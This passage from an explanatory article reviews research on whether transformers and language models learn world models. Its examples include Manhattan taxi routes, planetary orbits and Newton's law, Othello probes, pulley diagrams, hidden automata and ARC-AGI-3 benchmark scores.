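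Engineers can also change what the network has to predict. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, start from the fact that a transformer can look back at any earlier token. It has no particular reason to compress the past into one summary of the current state. They therefore add a small second network, g, which has to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next token. In simplified form, the loss becomes

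L = −log p(xₜ₊₁ | hₜ) + λ · distance(g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁), hₜ₊₁),

where h is the internal state and λ sets the weight of the new term. In the taxi case, this rewards the transformer for having a state from which "at this corner, go north" determines the next state. They prove that if both predictions are perfect, h must contain everything about the past that helps predict the future. From h one can predict the next token, then the next h, then the token after that, and so on to the end. Engineers remove the second network after training.

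On random walks, this raised the share of valid routes from 97.0% to 98.7% and success with random detours from 85% to 95%, compared with ordinary training of the same transformer. Beckmann and colleagues later measured the same two networks and found the clearest improvement in the streets, where probes identified the next intersection 94.8% of the time, up from 81.9%. But success in their harder detour test rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

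A different test of the streets gave the opposite result. Beckmann's group inserted an intersection's feature and a move, then checked whether the feature for the correct next intersection became more active. The network with the added objective scored 17.5%, compared with 39.7% for the ordinary one. They prefer the probes, partly because this other test gives the network only one past position when it normally relies on several. That is reasonable, but they also distrust the test because a network whose objective should have taught it the streets scored low, and this assumes part of what the test was supposed to find out.

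Adding an objective can also teach the wrong thing. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) study training a network to predict several future tokens at once. They trained a tiny model on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. When the model also had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened a link from A to D because C and D both lead to E, even though neither path contains that link. They call such illegal shortcuts structural hallucinations and propose keeping the predictions close to the network's actual later states. In Teoh and colleagues' comparison, though, ordinary multi-token training reached 95% on random detours, the same as Teoh and colleagues' own method, so these shortcuts don't always do visible harm.

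Longer training may also have mattered. Vafa's group trained the large random-walk network for one pass over its data, while Teoh's group trained a much smaller one for six passes because its performance had not leveled off after one. With ordinary next-token training, the smaller network stayed on real streets in 96.7% of rides, compared with 91.5% for the large one. Some of the failures that led to the 2024 conclusion may therefore reflect a network that had not finished learning.

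The added objective gives the network an inductive bias, a preference for solutions with compact states that change consistently. The network still has to learn the streets from the routes, because none of these design choices specifies where Broadway goes.

### What the network learned first

Beckmann and colleagues trained another copy of the small network on random walks and measured it at twelve checkpoints to see when each ability develops.

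| Training step | Legal moves recovered | Compass error | Intersections read reliably | Next intersection found | Rides with no illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 39% | 33° | 4% | 12% | 3% |
| 1,500 | 87% | 25° | 9% | 21% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 19° | 71% | 59% | 49% |
| 45,000 | 99% | 19° | 98% | 75% | 87% |
| 300,000 | 99% | 18° | 99.6% | 83% | 95% |

The network learned the legal moves and the compass first. At step 1,500, its features already contained most of the legal moves but reliably distinguished few individual intersections. It had apparently sorted intersections into types before it learned to tell them apart individually. It also navigated very badly at that point, and its routes improved as the position signal became more precise. The streets took longest to learn, and the probes were still improving at finding the next intersection when training ended.

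Early in training, then, the network had something closer to a set of heuristics for recognising the type of corner and heading for the goal. The map developed later, and the grouping by legal moves remained as part of it. The shortest-path networks have the compass without accurate legal moves, so they are not simply stuck at this early stage. The order comes from a single training run, so another dataset or architecture might produce a different one.

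The checkpoints also show that the compression score means little on its own. At step 200 the score was 0.404, close to its final value of 0.484, but only 1.8% of rides stayed on real streets.

### Does an unreliable map count as a map?

Vafa and colleagues count a network as having recovered the map only if it accepts every valid route and no others, and the random-walk network doesn't. The network does have a world model by the definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, because its activations represent the taxi's position and it uses them to choose moves. Neither study's measurements refute the other's on this point.

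A driver who loses his place and takes a wrong turn can still have a good paper map, and Beckmann's group makes essentially this argument about the network. The comparison is imperfect because a paper map is separate from the driver's idea of where he is, while the network uses the same features for both the map and its current position. Researchers assembled the complete map by averaging over many rides, which removes much of the noise that causes errors on a single ride, so a critic could reasonably say that the network never has the clean map they describe.

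The edits partly answer this objection, since they changed the next move as predicted at nearly every intersection. The correct position could also be read from the activations 99% of the time, even in the map-drawing test, so the map is usually available for the network to use.

It is less clear how far the unusual test conditions excuse the failures. Training included almost no long rides to a distant goal, but it did cover the streets on those rides. Someone who could read a map of Manhattan would not plan a route through buildings because the destination was 30 turns away. If a world model should let a system handle unfamiliar situations in a familiar place, these failures count against the random-walk network, whatever its activations contain.

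Beckmann and colleagues would rather ask how well a network carries out each part of "world modeling", such as representing the streets, tracking its position and choosing a direction, than whether it has a world model. Their question is more useful to an engineer, because training on more long rides might fix a network that loses its place, while the shortest-path networks probably need to be trained on different routes. The distinction matters less to a passenger, since a taxi that loses its place and one with a bad map can both end up on a street that doesn't exist.

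## Transfer to new problems, from planetary orbits to unfamiliar games

The taxi detours disrupted a task that the networks had already learned, whereas a transfer test gives them a new one. Suppose a visitor to Manhattan asks which of two hotels is nearer the river. Someone who has learned the map can answer, but someone who has only memorised fifty routes may not be able to. Similarly, a network's shortcuts should fail on a new problem that a model of the domain would help it solve.

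The person with the map may fail because they misunderstand the question or don't think of using the map. The person with the routes may succeed because they happen to know one that passes both hotels and then the river. So neither a failure nor a success proves whether a language model has a world model. Researchers need comparisons that make the other explanations less likely.

### How an inductive-bias probe works

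A small set of examples is consistent with many generalisations, so every learner has to prefer some over others. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use this preference, called inductive bias, to test whether a network has learned the states of a domain. If it has, its generalisations should be based on those states.

One of their domains is a corridor with five positions. They first train a network on sequences of random legal moves: left, right or stay. The probe then works as follows:

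1. Flip a coin for each position to give it the label 0 or 1.
2. Take 100 sequences of moves and label each one according to the position where it ends.
3. Fine-tune the network on these examples, which means training it a little further.
4. Have it label sequences that it has not seen.
5. Go back to the original network and repeat with new coin flips, 100 times in all.

The labels mean nothing, and a single set of examples may allow several reasonable generalisations. The researchers therefore look for consistency across the repetitions, using two scores:

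respecting state = P(same label | same position)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same label | different positions).

They rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. As with the compression and distinction scores, a network has to do well on both.

A linear probe shows whether a network's activations contain information about the state, while the inductive-bias probe shows whether the network relies on that information when it learns something new. The inductive-bias probe also doesn't depend on how the network encodes the state, so researchers can't make the mistake of choosing "black" and "white" instead of "mine" and "yours".

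### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

The main experiment imitates a step in the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed very accurate predictions of their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that ellipses can't help with, such as how hard the Sun pulls on a planet at a given moment.

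Vafa's group simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. One step ahead, the transformer's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had not moved. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

For the probe, the researchers replaced the coin flips with simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, because positions and speeds vary continuously. They compared the fine-tuned transformer with an "oracle", a small model that received those quantities directly. The probe, however, showed that the transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

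They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. The predicted arrows pointed in the wrong directions or had the wrong lengths. In a larger test with thousands of solar systems, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the transformer's predictions. They ran it on five samples and got five different formulas. One was

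F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which doesn't even contain the distance. When the researchers gave the true states to a very simple learner, which copied from the two most similar examples, the same program found Newton's law all five times. So the task was possible for a learner that had the right quantities.

Part of this test is open to the objection that no network could work out a planet's mass from its positions, because that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier star. The researchers partly addressed this by scaling the forces within each system when they tested the arrows. In the larger test, they supplied two true values from every system, enough to determine whatever stays constant within it. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Its implied law was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least weakens with distance but is still wrong.

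Vafa and colleagues interpret the five formulas as a sign that the transformer uses different heuristics for different slices of data. They may be right, but a program that can combine sines, cosines and exponentials will also find strange formulas in predictions that are merely inaccurate. The evidence that the transformer failed to recover the force is stronger than the evidence that it uses five separate laws.

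### The same test on large language models

Language models have read about Newton's law many times, so Vafa's group also tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. Each prompt described a planet orbiting a sun, listed 450 positions, and gave an "outcome" for ten of them. The model had to supply the rest. The outcomes were the strengths of the gravitational force, but the group didn't tell the models this.

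The paper's sample prompt shows how a solution would work. At position (−26.06, −7.01) the outcome is 0.00002908. The squared distance from the sun is 26.06² + 7.01², or about 728, and multiplying that by the outcome gives 0.0212. The same calculation at (−26.04, −7.08) also gives 0.0212. The outcome is therefore 0.0212 divided by the squared distance, and at (−20.28, −15.66) it should be about 0.0000323.

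Most of the models' answers were poor. All three could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so the result doesn't show that they lacked it. They may not have recognised that the law applied to a column of unlabelled numbers, or they may have recognised this but made mistakes over hundreds of calculations. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and the models date from 2025.

### Positions with the same legal moves

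Vafa and colleagues applied the coin-flip version of the probe to five kinds of network, on both the corridor and Othello. The table gives the scores for two of them. An LSTM is an older kind of network that carries a summary of earlier inputs from one step to the next. The untrained networks started the fine-tuning with random parameters.

| | Corridor: respects state | Corridor: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
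|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The networks trained on Othello moves produced legal moves at least 99% of the time, but on this probe the transformer did no better than an untrained copy. On the corridor, the transformer did worse than all four other architectures.

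The researchers then looked for what the networks were using instead. The three middle positions in the corridor all allow the same moves, and two different Othello boards can also have the same legal moves. All five kinds of network were more likely to give two different states the same label if the states had the same legal moves. For the transformer on Othello, the score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when they shared their legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't.

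A second experiment gave a similar result. The researchers took networks trained to predict Othello moves and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. When a predicted board was wrong, it often still had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. One would expect this from training that rewards only next-move prediction, because a mistake about a disc isn't penalized if it doesn't change which moves are legal.

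These findings seem to conflict with the linear probes that read 99.6% of Othello squares correctly. Part of the difference is that the probes were scored on single squares. If errors on the 64 squares were independent, a probe with that accuracy would get the whole board right only about 77% of the time (0.996⁶⁴). The coin-flip task is also unusual because it gives unrelated labels to two boards that differ by one disc, while a network that represents each square separately will naturally treat those boards alike. That could explain a low score for distinguishing boards, but not why the transformer sometimes gave the same board two different labels.

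A network that groups states by their legal moves can still keep the finer distinctions, as the Manhattan random-walk network did.

Vafa's group also tried more natural new tasks, such as judging which colour has more discs. After fine-tuning, the transformer trained on moves got this right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one, so learning to play helped with a new question about the board. Across the models, better scores on the inductive-bias probe generally went with better results on these tasks, but the trained transformer outperformed the untrained one despite a worse probe score.

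A third task was to judge whether Black had more discs along the edges. The untrained transformer reached 96.7% and the trained one 99.6%. Most of the trained model's accuracy therefore required no earlier knowledge of Othello, though 99.6% would look like impressive evidence of transfer without the untrained model for comparison.

### Changing the training to get Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford offer an explanation of why the orbit network failed. They point first to how Vafa's group encoded positions. Vafa's group had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001.

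The network learned the tokens' coordinates only roughly. Liu and colleagues tried to recover each token's coordinate from a weighted sum of the numbers that represent it in the released network. The best fit had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't represent distances accurately is unlikely to represent a force that depends on them.

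In smaller experiments with simple waves, the quality of the learned coordinates followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires a little more than twice as much data for the same quality. Liu's group tried giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which removes the problem but causes another one. Each predicted position becomes part of the input for the next prediction, small errors build up, and the planet crashes into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the network much better at recovering from such errors.

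These two changes improved the predictions but didn't produce Newton's law. The researchers also had to restrict how far back the network could look to get that result.

| | Network sees 100 past positions | Network sees 2 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for reading the force | About 0.9 | About 0.999 |
| R² for reading the ellipse's size and shape | About 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| Long-range predictions | Better | Worse |

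With a long history, the network could fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler would have done. With only two positions, it had to do something closer to Newton's method. For a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aₜ(Δt)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at a constant speed. The last term bends the path, and a is the acceleration due to gravity. The two positions give everything except a, so a network that predicts well has to compute something like the force. Although Newton's law is deeper, the more Newtonian network predicted less accurately over long periods than the one that fit a whole ellipse, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise.

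The three changes supply some knowledge, but engineers didn't write in a rule for gravity. The code doesn't contain 1/r², so the network had to learn how acceleration depends on distance. Using ordinary numbers gives it information about which places are close together. The limit of two positions builds in the fact that a planet's present position and velocity are enough to determine what happens next. Liu and colleagues chose that limit because they knew the form of Newton's equations. The same limit would suit a pendulum or a weight on a spring, so it helps much less than a formula for gravity would. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier study in which Lemos and colleagues gave more help by building Newton's laws of motion into a network, which then recovered the law of gravitation from orbits.

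Liu's group used linear probes and did not repeat the transfer test. Their network would probably pass, because the force can be read from it so accurately that it should need few examples to learn to output it, but nobody has shown this. The new problem was also easier, with one planet, one time step, and a sun of the same mass in every system. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network could handle situations unlike any in its training data, which is the main reason to want one, but their experiments don't test this.

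### When fine-tuning is the problem

Both the inductive-bias probe and the force experiment depend on fine-tuning, which may go wrong. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, studied this with a map of 5,075 real cities. The networks received only arbitrary city numbers, not coordinates, and the answers to geometrical questions, such as the distance between city 865 and city 4,879, or whether the lines joining two pairs of cities cross.

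For most of these questions, a linear probe could read the cities' coordinates from the trained networks, so these networks had learned a map. The map was a neat sheet in networks trained on angles and more like threads in those trained on distances. Networks that learned several kinds of question developed more similar maps, even when they shared no kind of question.

Park then invented Atlantis, a group of 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, and fine-tuned networks on questions about them. A network that could place the new cities on its existing map should have been able to answer other kinds of question about them too. But training on some kinds of question prevented this, even though the network had learned all seven kinds before. In those cases, it failed to add the new cities to its map properly.

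A network can therefore do poorly after fine-tuning either because it had no suitable representation or because fine-tuning didn't connect the new task to the representation it had. The badly learned coordinates in the orbit experiment support the first explanation, while the accurate linear probes for Othello make the second more plausible there.

### Counting pulleys

Researchers can also give a general language model an unusual problem and study its mistakes. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) borrowed a task involving pulley systems, which psychologists have used to study whether people imagine the ropes moving. A pulley system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With an advantage of 4, a person needs a quarter of the force but has to pull four times as much rope.

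The models received the diagrams as code in TikZ, a drawing language, rather than as pictures. Robertson and Wolff designed 30 pulley systems with mechanical advantages from 1 to 5. Systems with a higher advantage tend to have more pulleys, so the researchers added pulleys that redirect the rope without making the weight easier to lift. They also varied details that don't affect the advantage, such as ceiling height and rope thickness, which gave 810 diagrams. They gave each model every diagram five times.

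GPT-4o gave the right number 26.1% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus and two versions of GPT-4 were right about 23% of the time. Guessing among the five values would give 20%. The models' estimates tended to rise with the true mechanical advantage, most clearly for GPT-4o. The number of pulleys predicted the estimates better than any other feature, while ceiling height and rope thickness had no detectable effect. The models seem to have used a heuristic, roughly "more pulleys, more advantage", which works quite well unless some of the pulleys do nothing.

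In two further experiments, counting could not help. In the first, the models compared a working system with a jumble of the same parts. In the second, they compared a working system with one whose ropes were connected but transferred no force to the weight. The models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.80 in the first experiment. In the second it was 0.46, which is about what guessing would give.

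The first of these scores shows that the models did more than count, since both diagrams had the same number of pulleys. Robertson and Wolff think the models represented roughly where the parts were, but not how forces passed through them. A simpler possibility is that randomly placed parts produce odd-looking coordinates in the code, which a model could detect without representing a pulley system. All four models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but it would still be useful to identify a heuristic that works in ordinary cases and then create cases where it fails.

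### Oranges in the garage

In *PRAGWORLD* (AAAI 2026), Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues made small changes to everyday situations. In one conversation, someone asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage and hears that he didn't. The researchers change "didn't" to "did" and ask about the oranges again. Other changes swap two objects, alter a quantity, or replace "and" with "or". The benchmark has 2,614 conversations with yes-or-no questions.

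In the part of the benchmark written by hand, Microsoft's small model Phi-3.5-mini answered 79% of the original questions and 74% of the altered ones correctly. But it got an original and all its altered versions right in only 49% of cases, which tied for the highest figure in that part. Vashistha and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of conversations are brittle.

The 49% sounds worse than it is. If a model's errors were random, it would get both the original problem and a single altered version right in 0.79 × 0.74, or 58%, of cases, and adding more versions would lower that figure. As with the compression score for seating puzzles, frequent errors can look like the lack of a coherent model.

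The breakdown by answer is stronger evidence of a shortcut. Llama-3.2-3B mostly answered "no", so it was right on 99% of the questions whose answer was "no" and 17% of those whose answer was "yes". Qwen2.5-1.5B mostly answered "yes", and was right on 94% of the "yes" questions and 28% of the "no" questions. All the models in the study were small or several years old, so larger recent ones may not have these biases.

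Language models can do much better when researchers train them specifically to represent a changing situation. *From Word to World* (ACL 2026) trained them to simulate text environments, including a household game and an online shop. The models captured the environments' behaviour coherently if their training covered enough of what an agent might do there. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* reports that in the more structured environments, plans made in such simulators worked in the real environment over 90% as often as plans made there directly. For the online shop the figure was around 70%, but starting the simulation from a few real pages raised it to nearly 100%, because the shop's stock is hard to predict from general knowledge.

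### Working out a hidden machine

In the previous tests, the model received all the information at the start. In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) had models collect it themselves. They hid a finite automaton, here a small machine that reads words made of the letters a and b and accepts or rejects each one. A model could check whether the machine accepted a particular word. It could also submit a guess at the whole machine, and if the guess was wrong, it received a word that one machine accepted and the other rejected.

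One hidden machine accepted every word containing at least one b. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved it in three steps:

1. It proposed a machine that accepts nothing. The reply was that the hidden machine accepts "bba".
2. It proposed a machine that accepts everything. The reply was that the hidden machine rejects "aaa".
3. It proposed a machine that accepts words containing a b, which was correct.

Two classic algorithms for this task, L* and TTT, took six and nine steps, respectively. Neither takes into account that a simple rule is likely, but both always find the machine eventually.

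The models had more trouble with larger machines. The researchers used 80 machines and allowed twice as many questions as the better of the two algorithms needed. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 85% of the machines with four or five states. No model found more than 25% of those with eight or nine, while both algorithms found all of them. Models that didn't write out reasoning before answering found none with four or more states.

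Menaged and colleagues also checked why the models failed. They ran other standard algorithms, which work from a fixed set of examples, on the answers each model had collected. If one of these algorithms could identify the machine, the model had enough information but drew the wrong conclusion. If none could, the model had probably asked the wrong questions. Both kinds of failure occurred in every model, but weaker models more often failed to collect enough information. The models also wasted more questions as a session went on. After about 60 steps, even the most consistent model used around a fifth of its questions on things that earlier answers had already settled.

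Some of this may be due to the experiment's setup. At each step, the model received the earlier questions, answers and proposals, but not its own earlier reasoning, so it had to work out again which states it had identified and why. The researchers did this to make the models comparable and to keep the text short. A model that could keep notes might have done better, and one with a code interpreter could have implemented and run L*.

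Models can struggle to build an automaton even when they don't have to infer its rules first. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) had models construct automata for 90 problems classed as already seen and 180 classed as unseen. The models added states that didn't belong and lost track of constraints when they joined two parts. Hints helped with shallow mistakes, but the resulting automata were still inconsistent as a whole.

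### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 has a similar purpose. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, released it in March 2026. The best score by a leading AI model was then 0.50%, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July.

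In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, the foundation reported two scores for the model. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. These features control what a model retains from a long session. The Next Web headlined its article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

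The 62.7% is the score to compare with the earlier ones, and it's a very large improvement in six months. Anyone who concluded in March that language models couldn't work out the rules of unfamiliar games would have had to reconsider by September. The other 37 points show how much a score can depend on the code around the model. The same model produced both results on the same day, so the difference can't be due to anything extra the network had learned.

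But managing a model's context doesn't supply the rules of a game. If the harness preserves the discovery that a red tile opens a door, the model still had to make it. It would be different if engineers had put advice about particular games into the harness. The 99.9% is therefore a fair measure of what the model and OpenAI's software can do together, but not of what the network can do alone.

Even the lower score doesn't establish that GPT-6 Astra builds a world model of each game. It could have solved many of them with broad heuristics, such as trying every object once and repeating whatever changed the screen. By September, developers also knew the format and could have trained their models on similar games. Researchers could test these explanations by changing a single rule after GPT-6 Astra has solved a game, so that red tiles close doors instead of opening them. If it has a world model,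 it should need to update only that rule and should quickly find a new route using everything else it learned, whereas if it relied on a successful sequence of moves, it would have to start again.
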